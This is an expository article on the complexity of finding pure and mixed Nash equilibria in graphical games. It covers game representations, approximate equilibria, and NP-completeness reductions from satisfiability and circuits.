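# The computational complexity of finding Nash equilibria in graphical games

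## What is a graphical game, and what counts as a solution?

A graphical game is a game with many players in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of some of the others, called their neighbours. It can be drawn as a network, with a point for each player and a line between neighbours, to show who can affect whom directly. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of behaviour for every player such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have studied how much computation it takes to find an equilibrium of a graphical game, or to tell whether one exists. The answer varies enormously from case to case, and much of the variation comes from whether the computer is given the payoffs as one big table, many small ones, or programs.

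Two groups published graph-based models of games in 2001. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001), in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, proposed the simple version, with one point per player and a single round of simultaneous moves. Their examples include salespeople who compete only with salespeople in adjacent regions, and employees who deal only with a supervisor and with the people under them. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, used a richer kind of diagram, which also has room for chance events and for moves that follow one another. In one of their examples people own plots along a road that advances from north to south, and each owner's payoff depends on what that owner builds, on private information about the land, and on what the owners to the north, to the south and across the road build. (Littman, Kearns and Singh, in a follow-up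 paper, also list a framework that La Mura published in 2000.)

The textbook chapter *Graphical Games* (Kearns, 2007) describes these models as restrictions on direct payoff influences. Players can still influence each other indirectly. If a salesperson cuts prices, the neighbours may respond by cutting theirs, and their own neighbours may then do the same, so one price cut can affect the whole network even though every payoff is local.

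### Players, payoffs and neighbours

A finite game has a set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player. Each player picks one action without seeing what the others pick. A *profile* is a list of actions, one per player. A player's payoff function assigns a number to each profile, and higher numbers are better for that player. A player's *best reply* is an action that gives them the highest payoff, given what everyone else does.

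Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, add one more ingredient, a function that assigns to each player a *neighbourhood*: the set of other players whose actions can matter to that player's payoff. The payoff function then needs only the actions of the player and the neighbours as input. This leaves the underlying game theory alone. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any game at all becomes a graphical game if everybody's neighbourhood consists of everybody else. (They count players as members of their own neighbourhoods and Gottlob and colleagues do not, which is only a matter of bookkeeping.)

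One player can affect another's payoff without being affected in return. For example, a commuter cares about the bus driver's choice of route, but the driver may not care about the commuter's plans. The *graph of dependencies* ignores the direction of influence and joins two players whenever at least one is a neighbour of the other. Some papers, such as *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022), instead use arrows from each player to those whose payoffs the player can affect.

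### Five friends and an evening out

The game FRIENDS, which Gottlob and colleagues use as their running example, has five players. Frank, Pauline, Robert, Mary and George must each decide between a film and an opera. Frank would like the company of both Pauline and Robert. Failing that, Frank would rather see a film with Pauline or an opera with Robert, since Pauline is an expert on films and Robert on operas. Frank's payoffs therefore depend on two neighbours:

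| Frank goes to | Pauline film, Robert film | Pauline film, Robert opera | Pauline opera, Robert film | Pauline opera, Robert opera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| opera | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Pauline wants to be with Frank, preferably at the film. Robert thinks Frank talks too much, and likes opera. Mary wants to be with Robert, preferably at the opera. Each of these three has a single neighbour:

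| Player (neighbour) | both at the film | both at the opera | player at film, neighbour at opera | player at opera, neighbour at film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauline (Frank) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robert (Frank) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mary (Robert) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

George, the matchmaker, gets a payoff of 2 if Frank and Pauline both see the film, 1 if they both go to the opera, and 0 if they choose differently. His own choice doesn't affect his payoff. The dependency graph has five edges. Three connect Frank, Pauline and George in a triangle, one connects Robert to Frank, and one connects Mary to Robert.

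A *pure equilibrium* is a profile in which every player's action is a best reply to the rest. Two actions for each of five players make 32 profiles, and one could test them all, but the local payoffs offer a shortcut. Pauline's best reply is always to go where Frank goes. Robert's is to go where Frank does not, and Mary's is to follow Robert. So Frank's choice settles three others. If Frank sees the film, then Pauline is at the film and Robert at the opera, and Frank gets 2 either way, so staying put is a best reply. If Frank goes to the opera, then Pauline is there too, Robert is at the film, and Frank gets 1 either way. George can do anything. That makes four pure equilibria:

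| | Frank | Pauline | Robert | Mary | George | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | film | film | opera | opera | film | 2 |
| 2 | film | film | opera | opera | opera | 2 |
| 3 | opera | opera | film | film | film | 1 |
| 4 | opera | opera | film | film | opera | 1 |

All five players would be better off in the first or second profile than in the fourth, but the fourth is still an equilibrium because nobody gains by moving alone. Frank and George would each still get 1 if they switched to the film. Pauline would drop from 1 to 0 by leaving Frank, Robert would drop to 0 by joining Frank at the opera, and Mary would drop to 0 by leaving Robert.

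### Games without a pure equilibrium

FRIENDS has pure equilibria, but many games have none. The usual example is matching pennies, in which two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, Even gets 1 and Odd gets 0; otherwise Odd gets 1 and Even gets 0. In each of the four profiles, the player who lost would have won by turning their coin over, so none is a pure equilibrium.

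Matching pennies also shows why the graph of dependencies ignores the direction of influence. Suppose a third player, X, gets the same payoff whatever happens. If X plays "left", Even and Odd play matching pennies as before, and there is no pure equilibrium. If X plays "right", Even gets 1 for heads and 0 for tails, regardless of what Odd does, and there is a pure equilibrium in which Even shows heads and Odd shows tails. Anyone searching for a pure equilibrium therefore has to consider Even and Odd when choosing X's action, even though they don't affect X's payoff. Gottlob and colleagues use this kind of argument to justify drawing plain lines instead of arrows, since arrows would suggest that one can choose X's action first without considering the other players.

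The way out of matching pennies is to let players randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and players draw their actions independently. Write $s_j(a_j)$ for the probability that player $j$ plays action $a_j$, and $R_i(k;a)$ for the payoff to player $i$ from action $k$ when the neighbours play the combination $a$. The expected payoff of action $k$ is then

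$$u_i(k,s_{-i})=\sum_a R_i(k;a)\prod_j s_j(a_j),$$

where the sum runs over all combinations of the neighbours' actions, the product runs over the neighbours, and $s_{-i}$ stands for everyone's strategies except $i$'s. Averaging this over $i$'s own mix gives $u_i(s)$, the player's expected payoff. A *mixed equilibrium* is one mixed strategy per player such that nobody can raise this expected payoff by changing strategy alone. Equivalently, every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best reply. In matching pennies both players toss their coins fairly. Each wins half the time, and neither can improve on that against a fair coin.

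Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium. The proof is short. For any collection of mixed strategies $s$, let $g_{i\alpha}(s)$ be the amount that player $i$ would gain by switching entirely to action $\alpha$, or zero if there is no gain. Now shift each player's probabilities towards the profitable actions by the rule

$$s_i'(\alpha)=\frac{s_i(\alpha)+g_{i\alpha}(s)}{1+\sum_\beta g_{i\beta}(s)}.$$

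If both players in matching pennies show heads for certain, Odd would gain 1 by switching to tails, so the rule moves Odd to half heads and half tails and leaves Even, who is winning, at heads. At an equilibrium all gains are zero, so the rule changes no one's strategy. Conversely, suppose the rule changes no one's strategy at $s$. Each player $i$ uses at least one action that pays no more than $i$'s average payoff, so the gain from switching to it is zero. If any other action offered $i$ a gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the probability of the first action would shrink. Since no probability changes, all gains are zero and $s$ is an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an $s$ exists, because a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point in place.

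Graphical games are finite games, so Nash's theorem guarantees that each has a mixed equilibrium. Pure equilibria are the special case in which every player puts probability 1 on a single action, and the proof does not guarantee that the fixed point is pure.

### Approximate equilibria

Even when a game's payoffs are rational, its only equilibrium can involve irrational probabilities, which a computer cannot output exactly as fractions. Nash's paper gives an example, a simplified three-player poker game with exactly one equilibrium, in which the first player opens on a high card with probability $(21-\sqrt{321})/10$, about 0.308. Partly for this reason, most work on computing mixed equilibria allows a small error.

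There are two common ways to do so, and Deligkas and colleagues define both for payoffs between 0 and 1. In an *approximate equilibrium* with tolerance $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating:

$$u_i(s)\ge \max_k u_i(k,s_{-i})-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

In a *well-supported approximate equilibrium*, every action that a player uses with positive probability has an expected payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. Every such profile is also an approximate equilibrium with the same $\varepsilon$, since an average of nearly optimal actions is itself nearly optimal. The converse is false, as FRIENDS shows. If we halve all its payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1, then in the first equilibrium, where Robert is at the opera, the opera is worth 1 to Mary and the film 0. Suppose Mary now goes to the film with probability 0.1. Her expected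 loss is only 0.1, and nobody else's payoff depends on her, so this is an approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon=0.1$. But the film is worse for her than the opera by 1, so the profile is well supported only at $\varepsilon=1$, where every profile is well supported.

At $\varepsilon=0$, both conditions are those of an exact equilibrium. For small positive $\varepsilon$, players in an approximate equilibrium can gain little by deviating, but their strategies may be far from those of any exact equilibrium.

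### What makes a problem easy or hard

Computer scientists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length, such as the square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve, and "easy", "tractable" and "efficient" usually refer to polynomial time. Going through all profiles of a game is not efficient if the input is much shorter than the list of profiles. With two actions each, five players have 32 profiles and fifty players have about $10^{15}$.

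Checking whether a single profile is a pure equilibrium only requires comparing each player's current payoff with the payoff of each alternative action. With fifty players and two actions each, this takes fifty comparisons. Deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium is therefore in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is the equilibrium itself. A proof that no pure equilibrium exists may be much harder to find.

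The classic problem in NP is satisfiability. In one version there is a row of on-off switches and a list of rules, each of which names three switches and a position for each; a setting satisfies a rule if at least one of the three is in the named position. Does some setting satisfy all the rules? This problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP reduces to it. A *reduction* is a polynomial-time translation of the instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the answer. To show that a problem about games is hard, one translates rule lists into games, so that the game has an equilibrium exactly when some setting satisfies every rule. A fast algorithm for the games would then solve satisfiability as well. (The direction is easy to get backwards. Translating games into rule lists would only show that the game problem is no harder than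 satisfiability.)

A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most theorists doubt that P equals NP, but the question is open. Showing that a problem is NP-complete is also weaker than showing that it needs exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, conjectures that the switch problem needs exponential time. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, 许 (2026) reported for China Science Daily that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that one of its AI models had refuted the hypothesis, and that the company had verified the result in the proof-checking software Lean.

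Some questions about games appear to be harder than anything in NP. Call a profile a *strong equilibrium* if no group of players can change their actions together so that every member of the group gains. The first two equilibria of FRIENDS are strong, because everyone already gets the maximum of 2. The other two are not, because all five players could switch together to the first equilibrium and each go from 1 to 2. A strong equilibrium exists if there is a profile such that, for every group and every joint change, somebody in the group fails to gain. Fifty players form about $10^{15}$ groups, so there is no obvious quick way to check a proposed answer. Questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that for all $y$ some easily checked condition holds?" make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, one step above NP. An ordinary pure equilibrium also involves a "for all", over players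 and their alternative actions, but there are few enough of these to check one by one.

Nash's theorem guarantees that a mixed equilibrium always exists, so the computational task is to find one rather than to decide whether there is one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, note that Nash's proof is nonconstructive. It relies on Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point without giving a fast way to find it, and so leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. NP-completeness is poorly suited to such search problems because it relies on the possibility that an instance has no solution, so theorists classify the search for a mixed equilibrium with a different class, PPAD.

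## How is a game with many players written down?

Efficiency is measured relative to the length of the input, so the same method can count as fast or slow depending on how the game is written down. With $n$ players and two actions each, testing every profile takes $2^n$ tests. That counts as fast if the input is a table with a cell for every profile, but slow if the input is a few pages of small tables or a short program.

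Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, complain that many problems about multiplayer games are "easy" only because the input is exponentially long. They argue that if a problem is important, describing a typical instance cannot require an astronomical number of bits. Gottlob and colleagues distinguish three ways of describing a game, and their results differ sharply depending on which is used.

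### One big table

In *standard normal form*, a single table has a cell for every profile, and each cell lists every player's payoff. FRIENDS has 32 profiles and five players, so its table contains 160 numbers. In general, a game with $n$ players and $m$ actions per player requires $n\cdot m^n$ numbers. For 100 players with two actions each, that is $100\times 2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times 10^{32}$, whether each player's payoff depends on three of the others or all 99.

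Pure equilibria are easy to find in such a table. The computer checks the cells in order. For each player, it looks up the cells that differ only in that player's action, and rejects the profile if one of them gives the player more. Gottlob and colleagues point out that this takes only *logarithmic space*, meaning that the working memory, not counting the input, grows with the logarithm of the input length. The computer only has to keep track of the current cell, the current player and the alternative action. With 100 players and two actions each, 100 bits identify a cell, one bit per player. Any problem solvable in logarithmic space is also solvable in polynomial time, and many processors can share the work efficiently.

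Even strong equilibria, in which no group of players can gain by a joint change, are easy to find this way. There are fewer than $2^n$ groups, and the table has at least $2^n$ cells. No group has more possible joint changes than the table has cells. A computer can therefore try every combination of a profile, a group and a joint change in time polynomial in the size of the table.

None of this helps much with 100 players, because a computer that read $10^{18}$ payoffs a second would take about four million years to read the table once. Standard normal form is better suited to games with few players and many actions. A game with two players and 1,000 actions each needs only two million numbers. Gottlob and colleagues say the form is popular mostly because the earliest research concentrated on two-player games.

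### One small table per player

In *graphical normal form*, each player has a separate table, with a cell for every combination of actions by that player and the neighbours. FRIENDS now takes 28 numbers: eight each for Frank and George, who have two neighbours, and four each for Pauline, Robert and Mary, who have one. If all $n$ players have $d$ neighbours and $m$ actions, the tables contain $n\cdot m^{d+1}$ numbers. For 100 players with two actions and three neighbours each, that is $100\times 2^4=1{,}600$, plus a list of each player's neighbours. Doubling the number of players to 200 doubles the numbers in the tables to 3,200, but it multiplies the number of entries in standard normal form by $2^{101}$.

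Many papers call a game in this form a "graphical game". Gottlob and colleagues prefer "game in graphical normal form", because the payoffs of the same game, with the same network, can also be described differently.

### Payoffs computed by a program

A player's local table is small only if the player has few neighbours. Suppose that 100 players each choose between a film and an opera, and that one of them gets 1 for making the same choice as most of the other 99 and 0 otherwise. This player has 99 neighbours, so their local table has $2^{100}$ cells. A program can compute the same payoff in a few lines by counting how many of the others are at the film, checking whether the number is at least 50, and comparing the result with the player's own choice.

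The *general form* makes room for such players. The description lists the players and their actions one by one, but supplies programs for the rest. One kind of program outputs a player's neighbours, and another takes the actions of a player and the neighbours and outputs the player's payoff. (Formally the programs are deterministic Turing machines that write an output.)

A short program can run for a very long time, so Gottlob and colleagues add a time limit. The class $C_k$ contains the games $G$ in general form whose neighbourhood and payoff functions run in time $O(\|G\|^k)$, that is, in at most some constant times $\|G\|^k$ steps, where $\|G\|$ is the length of the game's description. They fix one value of $k$ and take all their games from $C_k$.

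The same polynomial time bound must apply to all games. Requiring only that each game's programs run in polynomial time would exclude no game whose programs always halt. A single game has finitely many profiles, so such programs halt within some fixed number of steps, and a constant is a polynomial. With one bound for all games, the problem of whether a pure equilibrium exists is in NP. A computer can check a proposed profile by running the payoff program once for each action of each player. The description lists all these actions, so there are at most $\|G\|$ runs, which take $O(\|G\|^{k+1})$ steps altogether.

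Without a common bound, the check could take arbitrarily long. For example, the payoff programs of Even and Odd could include an enormous computation. If its answer is "no", they play matching pennies, and if it is "yes", both get 1 whatever they do. This game has a pure equilibrium exactly when the answer is "yes", so deciding whether it has one also determines the result of the computation.

The problem can be hard even when every payoff is quick to compute. Gottlob and colleagues' hardness proof for games with unrestricted networks uses players with at most three neighbours and a fixed number of actions, so each payoff takes constant time to compute.

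UPC's *PNE* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, instead writes the limit into the game's description as a row of $t$ ones, and the payoff program stops after $t$ steps. A program that runs for a million steps therefore requires a million ones, so a game with slow programs always has a long input. In decimal notation, a limit of a million steps would take only seven digits, and a limit of $10^{30}$ steps would take 31.

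One can also replace the program with a Boolean circuit, a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate operates once, so the circuit's size limits its evaluation time. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, define a *circuit game* as one in which actions are strings of bits and each player has a circuit that turns everyone's strings into that player's payoff, expressed as a fraction. A standard construction turns a program that runs for $t$ steps into a circuit with a number of gates polynomial in $t$, and a program can evaluate a circuit gate by gate, so the two formats are about equally concise. They differ in that the general form requires a list of actions, while a circuit game can use strings of 100 bits to represent $2^{100}$ actions, far too many to list.

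### Converting one form into another

Converting the big table to local tables, and local tables to programs, takes little computation. To find player $i$'s neighbours, a computer looks for pairs of cells in the big table that differ only in one other player's action but give $i$ different payoffs. It then copies out one payoff for each combination of actions by $i$ and the neighbours. This takes time polynomial in the size of the big table, and the local tables never contain more numbers than the big one. To convert a local table to a program, it is enough to write a program that stores the table and looks up the right cell.

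Converting in the other direction can make a description far longer. The 1,600 numbers of the 100-player example become $10^{32}$ in standard normal form, and the majority-matcher's few lines of code become $2^{100}$ cells in graphical normal form. But programs can be converted quickly if players have few enough neighbours. Gottlob and colleagues say that a class of games has *small neighbourhood* if there is a constant $c$ such that no player has more than $c\log\|G\|/\log m$ neighbours, where $m$ is the largest number of actions any player has. The neighbours then have at most $m^{c\log\|G\|/\log m}=\|G\|^c$ combinations of actions, so a computer can run the program on all of them in polynomial time. For instance, if a description is 100,000 bits long and players have two actions, then a player with 16 neighbours gets a table of $2^{17}=131{,}072$ cells.

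The general form can represent any game with rational payoffs, since a program can always contain the full table, but it cannot give every game a short description. Consider games with $n$ players, two actions and payoffs of 0 or 1. The table of such a game takes $n2^n$ bits, so there are $2^{n2^n}$ of these games. There are far fewer short bit strings, so in any format, fewer than one game in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table. Programs only help with games that have some regularity, such as a payoff that depends on a simple count.

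A conversion can also change the set of players. Schoenebeck and Vadhan convert a graphical game with many actions per player into a circuit game with only two actions per player. Suppose a player has four actions, A, B, C and D. Three new players take that player's place. The first chooses between A and B, the second chooses between C and D, and the third decides which of them to follow. The third player gets the original player's payoff from the resulting action. The first gets the original player's payoff from their own pick, even when the third follows the second, and so has a reason to pick the better of A and B. The same holds for the second player with C and D. At an equilibrium, the third player therefore chooses between the best action of each pair, and the outcome is a best reply in the original game.

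The conversion replaces each player with $k$ actions by $k-1$ players arranged in a tree, and it takes only logarithmic space. It represents payoffs as circuits because each new player's payoff can depend on all the players who replaced a neighbour, and a table over all of them would be exponential in $k$. Each level of the tree can add error, so an approximate equilibrium of the new game with tolerance $\varepsilon$ yields one of the old game with tolerance $\lceil\log_2 k\rceil\,\varepsilon$, which is $2\varepsilon$ for four actions.

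### Polymatrix games and other short descriptions

Some games with large neighbourhoods have short descriptions that don't need programs. In a *polymatrix game*, as Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, defines it, every pair of players plays a separate two-player game. Each player has to choose the same action in all of their games, and adds up the payoffs:

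$$u_i(a)=\sum_{j\ne i} v_{ij}(a_i,a_j).$$

Here $v_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$ is what player $i$ gets from the game with player $j$. If $i$ doesn't care what $j$ does, one can leave that term out, so each player needs $m^2$ numbers per neighbour. The sizes for 100 players with two actions are as follows:

| Neighbours per player | Standard normal form | Graphical normal form | Polymatrix form |
|---|---|---|---|
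| 3 | about $1.3\times10^{32}$ | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 20 | about $1.3\times10^{32}$ | 209,715,200 | 8,000 |
| 99 | about $1.3\times10^{32}$ | about $1.3\times10^{32}$ | 39,600 |

Most payoffs, however, are not sums of this kind. FRIENDS, for example, is not a polymatrix game. If Frank's payoff at the film were one number for Pauline's choice plus another for Robert's, then his payoffs when both are at the film and when both are at the opera would have the same total as his payoffs in the two cases where they split up. But the totals are $2+0=2$ and $2+1=3$. Frank's payoffs do fit a variant that *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) examines, in which players receive the highest of their pairwise payoffs rather than the sum. At the film, he gets 2 for Pauline's company and 1 for Robert's, and at the opera he gets 1 for Pauline's and 2 for Robert's.

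The majority-matcher is not quite a polymatrix player either, but a player who gets a payoff of $1/99$ for each other person at the same event comes close. This player's best reply is still to join the majority when the others play pure strategies, but it may not be when they play mixed ones. Suppose there are only three others. One is certain to go to the film, and the other two each go there with probability 0.28. The expected number at the film is 1.56 out of three, so a player whose payoff depends on the number of companions prefers the film. But the film has a majority only if at least one of the last two goes there, which happens with probability $1-0.72^2\approx 0.48$, so the original majority-matcher prefers the opera. Replacing the original payoff with the per-companion one would therefore keep the same pure equilibria but could change the mixed ones.

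A table organised by head count describes the majority-matcher exactly. The payoff depends only on the player's own action and how many of the others are at the film, from 0 to 99, so the table needs just 200 numbers. Games in which every player's payoff depends only on their own action and such head counts are called *anonymous games*. *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) studies them and lists voting, traffic routing and auctions as settings where they arise. If the player gives some people's choices more weight than others', head counts are no longer enough, but the program would only need an extra list of 99 weights.

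Papadimitriou and Roughgarden describe several more formats. In *hypergraphical games*, groups of any size play separate games and add up the payoffs, which covers both polymatrix games and graphical normal form. In *congestion games*, players choose sets of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the description gives the delay on each road for every possible number of users. (There are also action-graph games, whose networks connect actions rather than players.)

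To cover all of these, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden define a *succinct game* as a set of valid descriptions together with two polynomial-time algorithms, $T$ and $U$. Given a description $z$, $T$ outputs the number of players and how many actions each has. Given $z$, a player and a profile, $U$ outputs the player's payoff. For polymatrix games, $z$ contains the two-player tables and $U$ adds up the player's payoffs from them. Every game of the same kind uses the same $T$ and $U$, so the same time limit applies to all of them. The class $C_k$ also fits the definition, with a $U$ that runs the payoff program contained in $z$. Rubinstein uses "succinct game" more concretely, for a game in which a circuit of polynomial size computes the payoffs.

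A succinct game is *of polynomial type* if the number of players and the number of actions per player are at most polynomial in the length of $z$. Games in general form meet this condition because they list every action. *Learning and Computation of $\Phi$-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) notes that games with several moves in a row often don't. An action in such a game is a complete plan, with a move for every situation that might come up, so a player with two possible moves in each of 30 situations has over a billion plans.

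### Payoffs behind a black box

At the opposite extreme, an algorithm may be given no description of the payoffs. In the *black-box* or *query* model, it submits a strategy profile and receives the payoffs, and theorists count its queries instead of its steps. One motive is that even a table of polynomial size can be inconveniently large, as *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* points out, so it is useful to know how much of the table an algorithm needs.

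Any algorithm that works with queries also works for games in general form, since one can answer a query by running the payoff programs. The reverse is not true, because an algorithm for general form can also read the programs' code. For example, a player might get 1 if the 99 others choose one particular combination of actions and 0 otherwise. The program has to spell out that combination, so one can find it by reading the code. With queries alone, one might have to try nearly all $2^{99}$ combinations first.

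If neighbourhoods are small, however, a modest number of queries can recover the whole game. *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) gives a simple method. If every player has two actions, 1 and 2, and is known to have at most three neighbours, the algorithm queries every profile in which at most four players choose action 2. If two of these profiles differ only in the action of player $j$, and player $i$'s payoff changes, then $j$ is a neighbour of $i$. This finds all the neighbours, because $i$'s payoff depends on at most four players, including $i$, and everyone else can stay at action 1. The payoffs from these queries also fill in the local tables.

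For 100 players this takes 4,087,976 queries, out of about $10^{30}$ profiles. These queries give the game in graphical normal form, with its 1,600 payoffs, and the algorithm needs no more of them to find an equilibrium. However, *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* notes that the total computation time is probably not polynomial, because finding even an approximate mixed equilibrium of a graphical game is PPAD-complete.

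## How hard is it to tell whether a pure equilibrium exists?

In standard normal form, a computer can look for pure equilibria by checking each cell of the table. In graphical normal form, the input is usually far shorter than the list of profiles. Gottlob and colleagues proved that, for games in this form, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even if every player has only three actions and at most three neighbours.

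The problem is in NP because a proposed profile is quick to check, so what remains is to translate satisfiability problems into games.

### From formulas to games

The switches in a satisfiability problem are usually called *variables*, which can be true or false, and the rules are called *clauses*, such as "$X$ or not $Y$". Satisfiability remains NP-complete when each clause has at most three variables and each variable occurs in at most three clauses, so Gottlob and colleagues start from such formulas.

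Their game has one player for each variable and one for each clause. A clause player's neighbours are the variables in the clause, and a variable player's neighbours are the clauses that contain the variable, so nobody has more than three neighbours. Everyone chooses between t (true), f (false) and a third action, u. The payoffs are as follows:

| Player | Payoff | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | 3 | plays t, and its variables all play t or f and make the clause true |
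| Clause | 2 | plays u, and its variables all play t or f and make the clause false |
| Clause | 2 | plays f, and at least one of its variables plays u |
| Clause | 1 | in all other cases |
| Variable | 3 | plays t or f, and its clauses all play t or f |
| Variable | 2 | plays u, and at least one of its clauses plays u |
| Variable | 1 | in all other cases |

The clauses A ("$X$ or $Y$") and B ("not $X$ or $Y$") are both true if $Y$ is true, whatever $X$ is. The game for the formula with these two clauses has two pure equilibria, in which $Y$, A and B play t and $X$ plays either t or f. All four players get 3, the highest payoff in the game, so nobody can gain by deviating.

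If we add a third clause, C ("not $Y$"), no setting satisfies all three, because A and B can both be true only if $Y$ is true. Suppose everyone starts at t. C's clause is false, so C gets 1 from t or f and 2 from u, and moves to u. $Y$ now also gets 1 from t or f and 2 from u, so it moves to u as well. A, B and C then each have a neighbour at u, so their best reply is f. But once they all play f, $Y$ gets only 1 from u and would get 3 from t or f. If $Y$ goes back to t, then A and B go back to t, C goes back to u, and the cycle repeats. If $Y$ plays f instead, B's clause is false and B moves to u.

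This sequence of moves never settles, but proving that there is no equilibrium requires excluding every other profile too. Gottlob and colleagues do this for all formulas at once. In an equilibrium, no variable player plays u, because all its clause players would then play f, and the variable player would do better with t or f. No clause player plays u either, because its variable players would then prefer u. So everyone plays t or f. The player for a false clause would prefer u, and the player for a true clause would prefer t to f. The only profiles left are those in which the variables satisfy every clause and all the clause players play t.

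The pure equilibria therefore correspond one to one to the settings that satisfy the formula.

The translation takes polynomial time because the local tables are small. A player with three actions and three neighbours needs $3^4=81$ numbers, so a formula with 50 variables and 50 clauses becomes a game with at most 8,100 numbers. In standard normal form, the same game would have about $5\times10^{49}$ numbers. Writing them down would take far longer than solving the original problem by trying all $2^{50}$ settings (about $10^{15}$), so the proof has no bearing on games in standard normal form. It does apply to the general form, since local tables are quick to convert into programs. (In general form the problem is NP-complete even if the network has no cycles.)

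### Two neighbours, two actions, two payoffs

Fischer, Holzer and Katzenbeisser (2006), in *The Influence of Neighbourhood and Choice on the Complexity*, proved that the problem remains NP-complete with two neighbours per player, two actions, and payoffs of 0 and 1. They start from a different NP-complete problem: given a Boolean circuit, is there an input for which it outputs "true"? They first rearrange the circuit so that NOT gates occur only directly after the inputs. The game then has the following players, who all choose between t and f:

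| Player | Neighbours | Gets 1 for playing (otherwise 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | none | either action |
| Positive literal | an input and the output gate | the input's action if the output gate plays t; t if it plays f |
| Negative literal | an input and the output gate | the opposite of the input's action if the output gate plays t; t if it plays f |
| AND gate | the two players that feed it | t if both play t; f otherwise |
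| OR gate | the two players that feed it | t if at least one plays t; f otherwise |

The smallest interesting case is the circuit "$x$ and not $x$", which is never true. Its game has four players: the input, the two literals, and an AND gate that is also the output. This game has no pure equilibrium. If the gate plays t, one literal copies the input and the other plays the opposite, so one of them plays f and the gate prefers f. If the gate plays f, both literals prefer t, and once they play t, the gate prefers t too.

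The same thing happens in larger circuits. When the output gate plays f, all the literals prefer t. There are no NOT gates above them, so every gate prefers t, including the output gate. The output gate must therefore play t in an equilibrium. The literals then pass on the inputs correctly, the other gates compute correctly, and t is a best reply for the output gate only if the circuit is true for that input.

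The problem does not stay NP-hard if the number of actions, distinct payoffs or neighbours is reduced any further, unless P equals NP. If each player has only one action, or every payoff is the same, every profile is an equilibrium. Fischer and colleagues show that the problem is in P if each player has only one neighbour.

Allowing approximate equilibria doesn't make the problem easier in these games if the equilibrium must still be pure. All payoffs are 0 or 1, so a player who can gain by deviating gains 1, and any pure profile that is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance below 1 is an exact one. Counting the pure equilibria is also hard. It is complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, because the equilibria again match the satisfying inputs one to one.

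Each player in this game depends on at most two others, but the output gate affects every literal, so it may have hundreds of lines when the network is drawn without arrows. In the game with variables and clauses, influence is always mutual and no player has more than three lines, but there are three actions. Lampis and Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, credit Schoenebeck and Vadhan with proving that the problem is NP-complete even with only two actions and at most three lines per player.

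In 2015, Thomas and van Leeuwen published an algorithm that they claimed decides in polynomial time whether any two-action graphical game has a pure equilibrium. If it worked, P would equal NP. Lampis and Lu conclude that this claim is wrong, as is another in the same paper about networks that resemble trees.

### Players who can't tell their neighbours apart

One might hope that the problem gets easier if players only care how many of their neighbours choose each action, and not which ones. Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2010), in *Equilibria of Graphical Games with Symmetries*, examined four versions of this idea. A player's payoff may depend on the player's own action plus a head count of the neighbours, or only on a head count that includes the player. In each case, the payoff function may vary from player to player, or everyone may have the same function and the same number of neighbours.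 All four versions are NP-complete, with two actions per player and the following restrictions:

| Class | Payoff depends on | Same function for everyone? | NP-complete with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | own action and head count of neighbours | no | 2 neighbours, 2 payoff values |
| Symmetric | own action and head count of neighbours | yes | 2 neighbours, 2 payoff values |
| Self-anonymous | head count including the player | no | 2 neighbours, 2 payoff values |
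| Self-symmetric | head count including the player | yes | 2 neighbours, 3 payoff values; or 4 neighbours, 2 payoff values |

(The result for anonymous games is due to Schoenebeck and Vadhan.)

In the proof for symmetric games, every player has the same rule: play 1 unless both neighbours play 1, in which case play 0. A player's payoff is 1 for following the rule and 0 for breaking it. Each player therefore acts as a NAND gate in equilibrium, and one can build any Boolean circuit from NAND gates. The inputs are groups of three players who are all neighbours of one another. In equilibrium exactly two of the three play 1, and it can be any two, so a given member of the group can play either 0 or 1. The proof also uses a group of five players who can be in equilibrium only if a chosen player plays 0. If that player plays 1, adjacent players around a loop of odd length would have to play opposite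 actions, which is impossible with two actions.

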